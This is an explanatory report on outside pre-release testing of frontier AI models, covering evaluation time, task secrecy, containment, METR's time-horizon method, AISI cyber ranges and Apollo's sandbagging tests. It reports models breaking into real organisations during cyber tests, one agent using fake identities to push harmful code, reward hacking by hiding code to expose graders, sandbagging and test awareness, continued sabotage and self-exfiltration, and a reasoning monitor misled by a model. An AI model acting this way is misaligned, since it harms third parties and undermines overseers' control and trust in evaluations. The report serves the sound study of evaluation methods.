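According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They found no developer that had given outsiders more than this, and many have given less. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, and later ten working days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Testers with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to build new tests, adapt the harness or repeat failed runs.

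The number of days can also be misleading. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, and its report includes a diary:

- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint.
- 7 November: it received another.
- 10 November: OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist.
- 11 November: OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final.
- 12 November: OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected results from that checkpoint, and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.
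- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

METR collected most of its published results after the warning, when it had two days left before the draft was due to go out. A tester could ask for a clause that restarts the testing period whenever the developer replaces or repairs the model. Readers of a system card should look for how many days the tester had a working version, which may be far fewer than the total.

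The developer has to assign staff to support a longer evaluation, and may have to delay the release. If the model is still changing, the tester may also evaluate a version that differs from the released one.

### Why testers keep their tasks secret

Testers also have reason to keep their tasks secret, because a test of problem-solving works only if the model has not already seen the problem. A developer that obtained the tasks could train on them deliberately, but accidental training is probably more likely. Each time a tester runs a task, the task's text and the model's attempt at it go to the developer's servers. If the developer logs this material and later trains on it, the next model may already have seen the task and even a working solution. Its score will then rise without a matching improvement in general ability, and an outsider would have trouble detecting this from the score.

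Models recognise some tests. In one run, GPT-5 correctly identified its task in its reasoning as a well-known METR challenge called "Fix Embedding". It could have learned about the test from published descriptions, so this doesn't show that logs were the source.

The usual protection is zero data retention, which means the developer does not store the tester's prompts or the model's replies. OpenAI offers it to external testers where needed, but a tester may not get it together with other kinds of access. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could see the model's reasoning only in versions without zero data retention. It examined the reasoning in 81 transcripts, none of them from HCAST, the large set of software tasks that supplied much of its main result. METR does not say whether it left HCAST out to keep the tasks secret, but it hoped to examine reasoning across all its main tests in future. Any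 tester with unpublished tasks would face the same choice between reading the reasoning and keeping the tasks out of the developer's logs, so it makes sense to negotiate for both at once.

If a tester keeps its tasks secret, the developer can't point out faults in them. METR found seven problematic tasks among its own when it reviewed failed runs. Sharing a few sample tasks, or old ones the tester no longer uses, would allow some checking without revealing the full test.

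### When outside tests reached real systems

Switching off a model's safeguards gives the tester a more dangerous model to contain. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that they had failed to contain such models in cyber tests.

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the Hugging Face break-in had started in an internal test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six runs took place in or through environments provided by the security company Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular that neither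 had noticed. The two affected organisations Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it tested internet access, so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to win over the maintainer, who refused. AISI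 has found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The runs began on 25 July, with no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had not told the models to stay away from real people. In some runs, an error in the task had also made it appear to the model that it could not succeed within the rules.

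Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of this, and its fuller assessment concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear instructions therefore help with some models, but testers can't rely on them to contain every model.

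### The new safeguards and their cost to outside scrutiny

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It restarted the internal ones first. By 31 August it had also resumed external cyber tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports, but with new conditions. It asked every organisation testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

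- Run tests in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Check the environment for weaknesses beforehand, including by having the model look for them under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the model can solve the task without leaving the permitted area.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, in the form of instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
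- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

AISI made similar changes. Its staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside tests, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

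Monitoring needs to cover what the model does as well as what it writes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that examined the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

These measures could reduce what outsiders learn. Attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it would be in their hands. If every prompt spells out the limits, testers will also learn less about what a model does when a user forgets to. AISI discovered how far Mythos 5 would go partly because it had not told the model to leave real people alone. Anthropic's own pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Testers can instead use simulations to study what models do without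 such instructions, as Anthropic has since done. In its replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models might behave differently in the real world.

The new rules also give developers more influence over outsiders' methods. If a tester of a pre-release Anthropic model wants internet access, the tester and Anthropic now jointly check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This is reasonable after what happened, but a developer could use the same process to turn down an inconvenient test. A tester could ask for written reasons for any refusal and the right to publish them. Small organisations may struggle to build hardened environments, and the extra checks will use up some of their few working days.

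Poor containment also reduces scrutiny. The incidents halted Anthropic's external cyber tests for several weeks, and another serious failure could make developers reluctant to share models that lack safeguards. Good security can allow deeper access. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers could examine a model's internals through a controlled interface while the model stays on the developer's servers, and that measures such as temporary accounts and activity logs would reduce the remaining risk.

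The new practices restrict how outsiders run dangerous cyber tests, but they give developers no reason to withhold documents, interviews or transcripts. The investigation of the incidents shows why access to these matters. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

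## Running the tester's own tests and checking that the scores are valid

Outside testers rarely have time to write new tests, so they usually bring ones they have already built. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, AISI measures how far a model gets in attacking a simulated network, and Apollo Research tests whether a model performs worse when it has a reason to. Each tester condenses many runs into a few figures and then has to check that they reflect what the model can do.

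### METR's time horizon

METR usually reports a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, not that it works for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

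The version METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The procedure, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, runs as follows:

1. *Time people on the tasks.* METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.
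2. *Set up the model.* METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, which it keeps apart from the tasks it scores.
3. *Run every test task six times.* Each run starts afresh and continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. In the original version METR ran each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
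4. *Review the runs.* Software and people look for successes that the model got by cheating, and METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.
5. *Fit a curve.* METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0, to the successes and failures.

The curve has this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely.

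Suppose, to take an invented example, that a suite has only four tasks and a model attempts each one six times.

| Human time for the task | Successes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 97% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 76% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 24% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 3% |

The best fit has a β of about 1.15 and a 50% horizon of two hours, although the suite contains no two-hour task. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, which is the more useful figure for someone who needs a dependable model.

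Four tasks would be far too few in practice, and even 228 leave a lot of uncertainty. METR estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random, with repeats, and refitting the curve many times. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's best estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A system card that quotes only the best estimate leaves out how wide these ranges are.

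A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it would therefore have helped with some tasks of this length but not others.

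The formula treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose almost as the formula predicts. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This is mainly a reason for caution about the historical trend, since recent frontier models have horizons well past 30 minutes.

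The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 when it moved to the new suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, so a reader comparing horizons from two reports needs to check that both used the same suite.

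### AISI's cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag exercise can test one hacking skill at a time, but a real attacker has to find a way into a network, collect passwords, move between machines and take control of the target system. A cyber range is a simulated network where a model has to do all of this in sequence.

The tester divides the attack into stages and gives each one a result that software can check, such as a password the model could obtain only by breaking into a particular machine. The model gets a goal, a set of tools and a fixed budget, and tries to complete the whole attack. For each run, the tester counts the stages the model completed and records whether it reached the final goal. AISI has seen range results change between snapshots of the same model, so the report also has to identify which snapshot was tested.

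The average number of stages reached and the number of complete attacks can give quite different impressions. On a range with ten stages, one model might stop at stage six in every run, while another finishes the attack in half its runs and gets stuck at stage two in the others. Both average six stages, but only the second can carry out the attack. The average is more useful for tracking progress while no model can finish.

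Complete attacks are rarer and take many runs to measure. A model that would succeed a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten runs in a row, so ten failures don't show that a model can't do it. If the stages must be completed in order and a model never gets past stage three, the tester can't learn how it would do at stage seven without starting some runs there.

Ranges still simplify an attacker's work. For example, if nobody is defending the simulated network, an attack that a real company would notice still counts as a success. A report should state whether the range had defenders and, if so, what they could do.

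### Apollo's tests for sandbagging

METR and AISI want to measure the model's best performance. Apollo tests whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid the consequences of a good score.

Apollo compares a model's accuracy in two conditions and reads its reasoning. In the sandbagging condition, the context implies that high scores might lead the developer to remove the skill through further training (unlearning) or block the model's deployment. In the counterfactual condition, the context gives the model no such reason to do badly.

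If a model answered 95 of 100 questions correctly without the incentive and 60 with it, the tester would have strong evidence of sandbagging. If it answered 60 correctly both times, it probably didn't know the other answers. However, a model that underperformed in both conditions would produce the same pattern, so the tester needs other evidence of what the model can do.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 got every question right in both variants of Apollo's question-and-answer test and scored 99.6% on a related task involving strategic deception. But in 52% of samples from the sandbagging condition, which gave the model an incentive to underperform, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. Apollo found no signs that strong in the counterfactual samples, which lacked the incentive, so the incentive apparently prompted the suspicion.

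A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to answer honestly, so the correct answers in those samples are weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the consequences were real. The other 48% of the sandbagging samples are more reassuring because GPT-5.5 almost always answered correctly in them too, though it may sometimes have suspected a test without writing this down. Apollo's result makes simple, consistent sandbagging by GPT-5.5 less likely, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a situation it believed was real.

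### How elicitation and budget change a score

The result of a capability test is limited by how well the tester elicits the model's abilities. To draw these out, AISI rewords prompts, adds tools, fine-tunes the model and adjusts settings such as how much randomness it uses.

Performance on long tasks depends especially on how the harness handles memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack may produce more than that. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses earlier work while keeping what the model still needs. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. The choice of harness can change a score greatly. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with another, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

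The effect isn't always large or easy to predict. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. The horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for OpenAI's o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in success rates, and both did better with Vivaria. On the enlarged suite, o3's two horizons were nearly identical, at 116 and 119 minutes.

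The token budget also affects performance. AISI tested models on its cyber ranges with 10 million tokens and with 100 million, and the larger budget improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million. With more tokens, a model can try more approaches, recover from more mistakes and check more of its own work. This is particularly useful in hacking because it is often obvious when an attempt has succeeded.

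Such a score is a lower bound, because an attacker who spends ten times as much might get further. A plateau in scores would be better evidence that the tester was near the limit, but only for that harness, since a new tool might raise scores again.

OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. If one attempt costs $500 and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker would expect to spend $10,000 per success. That may be cheap for a criminal group, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring. The calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying, but a real target might notice the first failed attempt and fix the vulnerability.

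A tester with little time can't thoroughly elicit every capability. In its first year, the AI Security Institute worked towards a system of tiers. It would first run automated tests for a few days to look for signs of concern. If these found a relevant jump in capability, the institute would spend one or two weeks on tailored elicitation and some expert red-teaming. For the largest jumps or most worrying findings, it would spend several weeks, possibly including trials in which people attempt tasks with and without the model. This is sensible, but if a quick test missed a dangerous capability, the institute would not run the closer tests that might have found it. The institute said it was an open question how far the quick tests could replace the slow ones.

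OpenAI now asks outside testers to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, because users are likely to rely on Codex. This reduces the chance that a weak harness built by the tester will make a model look harmless, but it doesn't test what a determined attacker could do with a specialised harness.

### When the model cheats

A model can also score higher than its ability warrants by reward hacking, such as finding the answer file or altering the program that marks its work. The tester can detect this only by looking at how the model got its score.

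METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people look for others by hand. Several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The models' written reasoning also helps, since the automated monitor that METR used to look for sandbagging in GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating too.

Reclassifying a few runs can change a time horizon a great deal, because a frontier model completes few of the longest tasks. In the four-task example above, if reviewers found that both successes on the four-hour task were cheating and counted them as failures, the model's horizon would drop from two hours to about one. The first estimate of GPT-5.4's horizon was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about six after METR's reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

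METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways, but the review could not produce a usable figure. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

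| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if the runs had not happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, which is too harsh if it took the shortcut only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded, and credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. None of the intervals accounts for uncertainty about which treatment is right.

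METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be correct, but it relies less on METR's own test than readers might assume of an outside tester's conclusion.

Cheating is also a finding in its own right, since a company that uses the model for real work will want to know how often it takes forbidden shortcuts. METR thinks that the wording of the task and the harness's prompts affect how often models cheat. A tester can reduce cheating by stating the rules clearly and fixing the weaknesses that models exploit. It should also record the cheating rate with and without those instructions, because otherwise it improves the capability score but loses evidence about the model's behaviour.

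### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

Refusals can make a capable model look weak. One example is a benchmark of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, described by Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) in *GDPx*. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Astra comes first when cybersecurity, biology and alignment are left out. The firm attributed Gemini's lead in biology to looser filters.

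A refusal is a valid result if the tester wants to know what an ordinary user can get from the model, but it is an error if the claim is about underlying capability. To support a capability claim, the tester needs a helpful-only version of the model, or at least a count of the refusals. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 30%, but it solved half of the tasks it attempted. Its score without refusals could be from 30% to 70%, because the model may refuse the kinds of task it is best or worst at.

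Contamination usually pushes scores up, whether the model saw a task in training or finds the answer online during the test. A tester can keep its tasks secret, and can also check for memorisation by asking the model for details of a task before showing it the task. If the model can supply a file name or number that appears only in that task, its score on the task is suspect. If it can't, the tester learns less, because a model can benefit from having seen a solution without being able to recite it.

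Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. A missing file may make a task impossible, or a marking program may reject a correct answer because the instructions didn't mention the required format. If 10% of tasks were impossible, a perfect model would score 90%. Other faults raise scores, for example when the solution is still in a software project's history. When METR revised its suite, it mostly changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

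The most useful tasks to inspect are those with odd-looking results, such as an easy task that every strong model fails or a hard one that a weak model solves. A tester should also inspect some ordinary results, since it would otherwise find only the faults it expected.

Marking can introduce errors even when the task is sound. AISI uses language models to mark open-ended answers against expert-written criteria, and calibrates their marking against that of human experts. Without that comparison, an automated marker that gave long or confident answers undeservedly high marks could shift every result in the same direction, and running more tests would not reveal the error.

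### When the test runs out of hard tasks

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If the model in the four-task example had succeeded in every run, even on the 16-hour task, the tester would know only that its horizon was probably longer than 16 hours. If it had failed half its runs on the 16-hour task and no runs on the other tasks, the estimate would be 16 hours but would depend entirely on that one task.

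METR reached this point in 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from five hours to 66. METR then gave Claude Mythos Preview an estimate of "at least 16 hours". Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

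The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, where accuracy matters most. When METR released the suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. Paying several experts to work on the same task for days is expensive, and some of them will fail, so their attempts give METR no completion time. If the estimate for one long task is off by a factor of two, the horizon of a model near the ceiling could change noticeably.

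A figure such as "at least 16 hours" can show that a model has passed a ten-hour threshold, but not that it remains below a 40-hour one. It also hides differences between models, since two that both exceed 16 hours may be far apart. A test can also be too hard. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx, so those tasks can't yet show which model is better at law.

METR responded to the ceiling by changing what it measured. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using only five tasks over ten business days of API access. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested how well the model could assess conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether AI was already dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, and whether Opus 5.5 would do so. It did not try to verify whether the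 model had passed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Five difficult tasks can be closer to real research than hundreds of easy ones, but the overall conclusion then depends heavily on which five the tester chose.

On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR tested public models on capabilities that could speed up AI research, and warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered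 none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are relevant to an older criticism of the time horizon. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR's original tasks have answers that software can mark, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges most of this, and has found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The new tasks address part of the problem but depend more on human markers.

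Data from inside companies suggest that the gap is large. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. On those figures, the agents' 50% horizon for real work would be only a few hours, compared with METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in the spring.

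Part of that gap may come from how the two organisations judge task length. METR times people who are new to a task, roughly like a new employee or a freelancer. OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect its own researchers, who already know the code. A job that takes them three hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. Still, success on OpenAI's tasks varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, and no single time horizon can describe both.

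### What a report has to disclose

OpenAI lists the details it thinks standards for outside evaluations should require, subject to security and confidentiality. The right-hand column below gives a mistake that each detail helps a reader avoid.

| What to disclose | Details | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Whether the test estimates a capability, compares models or tests safeguards | Treating a fair comparison as a measure of the strongest possible performance |
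| The tasks | The skills and behaviour they test, in enough detail to judge their relevance | Assuming that success at tidy coding tasks carries over to all research |
| The system tested | The model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Mistaking a filter's effect for a lack of ability |
| The budget | Tokens, turns, attempts, time and cost, including cost per success where it applies | Reading a score that is still rising as a ceiling |
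| The elicitation | How the tester drew out the performance, and how close this comes to the claim | Mistaking the weakness of a harness for the weakness of a model |
| The validity checks | How the tester looked for cheating, refusals, contamination, sandbagging and test awareness, and how confirmed cases changed the score | Accepting points that the model did not earn |

A tester should report the number of runs and an uncertainty interval for each main result. It should also decide how to score cheating and refusals before it sees the results, and publish the scores under the alternative rules if the choice makes a large difference. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the tester, or a developer reviewing the draft, picked the most convenient rule.

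METR explains its scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol well. It names the suite and the harness, says that OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, defines cheating, gives all three estimates, and explains why none is reliable. Readers can therefore see how strongly the result depends on the treatment of cheating. But METR does not give the cheating rate or the token budget, so readers can't tell how many runs were in dispute or whether a larger budget would have raised the score.

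## Judging what a test of an earlier snapshot says about the released model

METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had supplied. Many outside testers have to work with an earlier snapshot. Their results may be accurate for that snapshot but mislead readers about the released model, because the developer may have kept training the model for weeks afterward.

### Why testers receive unfinished models

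The main reason for testing an earlier snapshot is the launch schedule. If the final version is ready ten days before launch and a tester needs twenty business days, either the tester starts on an unfinished model or the developer delays the launch. Training therefore often continues while the tester works.

Early testing also gives the developer time to fix what the tester finds before the model is released. But those fixes change the model, so the tester's report becomes a less accurate description of the released version.

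Some developers share both early and late versions of a model, as OpenAI did with o3. This is better than sharing only an early version, but OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute doesn't specify whether every tester had both or which one produced each published result. AISI also received an early version of o3's safeguards, so its safeguard results may not apply to the released model.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. It does specify otherwise for AISI's tests of cyber capabilities and misalignment, which used earlier snapshots. Anthropic's own examination of the model's internals also relied largely on an early snapshot. The general statement is therefore a poor guide to the outside results, and a reader has to check the description of each test.

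AISI tested an unfinished version of Opus 5 for misalignment and, for comparison, reran the tests on the release versions of four other Claude models. In one test, AISI started the model partway through a transcript in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is between an unfinished model and a finished one.

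### What can change before release

Further training usually makes a model more capable, though not evenly. When Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. As a precaution, it gave its decision-makers the scores achieved by any snapshot, not only the final one.

Refusals can change a great deal between an early snapshot and the released model. Early snapshots of Opus 4 were too obedient to the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a user's conversation begins. When the system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products, they complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as older Claude models. When asked about their goals, early snapshots also gave various answers, including ending human civilisation, whereas the final version usually gave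 only harmless ones.

Other results changed little. Anthropic found that in less than 0.25% of the released Opus 4's outputs, the model's reasoning included doubts that its answer left out, and the rate had been similar earlier in training.

Readers also can't assume that a developer fixed a fault before release just because it knew about it. Anthropic found that if Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself off the company's servers, it would generally carry on. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model.

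A later snapshot may also be better at recognising tests. In one Apollo Research scenario, the model can replace its successor's files with its own. Models began checking the file sizes and noticed that the files were too small to contain a real AI model, so Apollo made them more plausible. If a later snapshot behaves better in such a scenario, the developer may have improved its behaviour, or the model may just have recognised the test.

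Finally, the product around a model can change what users get, which a test of the model alone would miss. Opus 5's classifiers can switch a conversation to the older Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran its automated behaviour tests with this system on, the scores were slightly worse on several measures because Opus 4.8 is a little less well behaved. Anthropic still considers the complete system safer, since Opus 4.8 is less able to help someone with harmful aims.

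### What an early result still supports

If an early snapshot can carry out a cyberattack, the released model probably can too, unless later training weakened that skill. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 shows that a model may lose some ability in one field while gaining in another, but someone judging the risk would be unwise to assume such a loss without evidence. Even if the developer adds refusals or filters, an attacker who gets past them can still use the underlying skill.

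A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. It was already weak evidence about the snapshot, and more training may let the model succeed later, so an early result never sets an upper limit on what the released model can do. If a developer cites an outside test of an early snapshot in a system card to argue that the released model can't do something, the reader should look for evidence from the final version before accepting the claim.

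Later training can make a model more or less honest, and a change meant to improve one behaviour can affect another, so the released model may behave better or worse than an early snapshot. If a tester finds that an early snapshot deceives people, the reader learns that the developer had a fault to fix, but not whether the developer fixed it. Good behaviour in an early snapshot may also be lost before release.

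### Ten runs each of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps per run. No model had completed it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer snapshot had completed it in six of ten runs. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

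The completion rate doubled, from three runs in ten for the April snapshot to six in ten for the May snapshot, but ten runs of each are too few to establish that the newer one was better at this attack. The exact 95% interval for the April snapshot's true success rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times only about 2.5% of the time. The interval for the May snapshot is about 26% to 88%, so both results would be unsurprising from a model that succeeds half the time.

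Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. Suppose that the snapshots were equally good. The 20 runs produced nine successes, and under this assumption those nine were equally likely to fall in any of the 20 runs. The probability that exactly three fell in the ten April runs is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{9}} = \frac{120 \times 210}{167{,}960} \approx 0.15$$

The same calculation for the other possible splits, counting both those in which April did better and those in which May did, gives these probabilities:

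| How the nine successes split between the snapshots | Probability if the snapshots were equally good |
|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 63.0% |
| 6 and 3 | 30.0% |
| 7 and 2 | 6.4% |
| 8 and 1, or 9 and 0 | 0.5% |

A split at least as uneven as AISI's would therefore occur about 37% of the time by chance alone (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they claim a difference. Given the three successes in April, the newer snapshot would have needed nine in May to meet that standard, because eight would have given a figure of about 7%.

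The snapshots may still have differed in ability. The newer one's true success rate could be anywhere from 12 percentage points below the older one's to 60 points above it, on an approximate 95% interval. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each snapshot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so that could take four or five billion tokens for each snapshot.

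Results on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, make it more likely that the improvement is real. The April snapshot never completed the range and got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, while the May snapshot completed it in three of ten runs. If AISI also made ten attempts in April, combining the two ranges lowers the p-value to about 0.07, which is suggestive but still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

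The comparison hardly matters for some decisions, because three completions in April had already shown that the model could take over a small, undefended network. The newer results matter more to someone estimating how reliably an attacker could do this. They also matter more to someone who had treated the April failure on Cooling Tower as a limit, since that limit held for only about a month.

Later reports can also leave out which snapshot produced a result. AISI's summary of its Opus 5 tests gives Mythos Preview's record on Cooling Tower as three completions in ten attempts, without mentioning the earlier snapshot that had none. A tester should therefore repeat the snapshot's date or version number wherever the result appears.

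### Apollo's warning about an early Claude Opus 4

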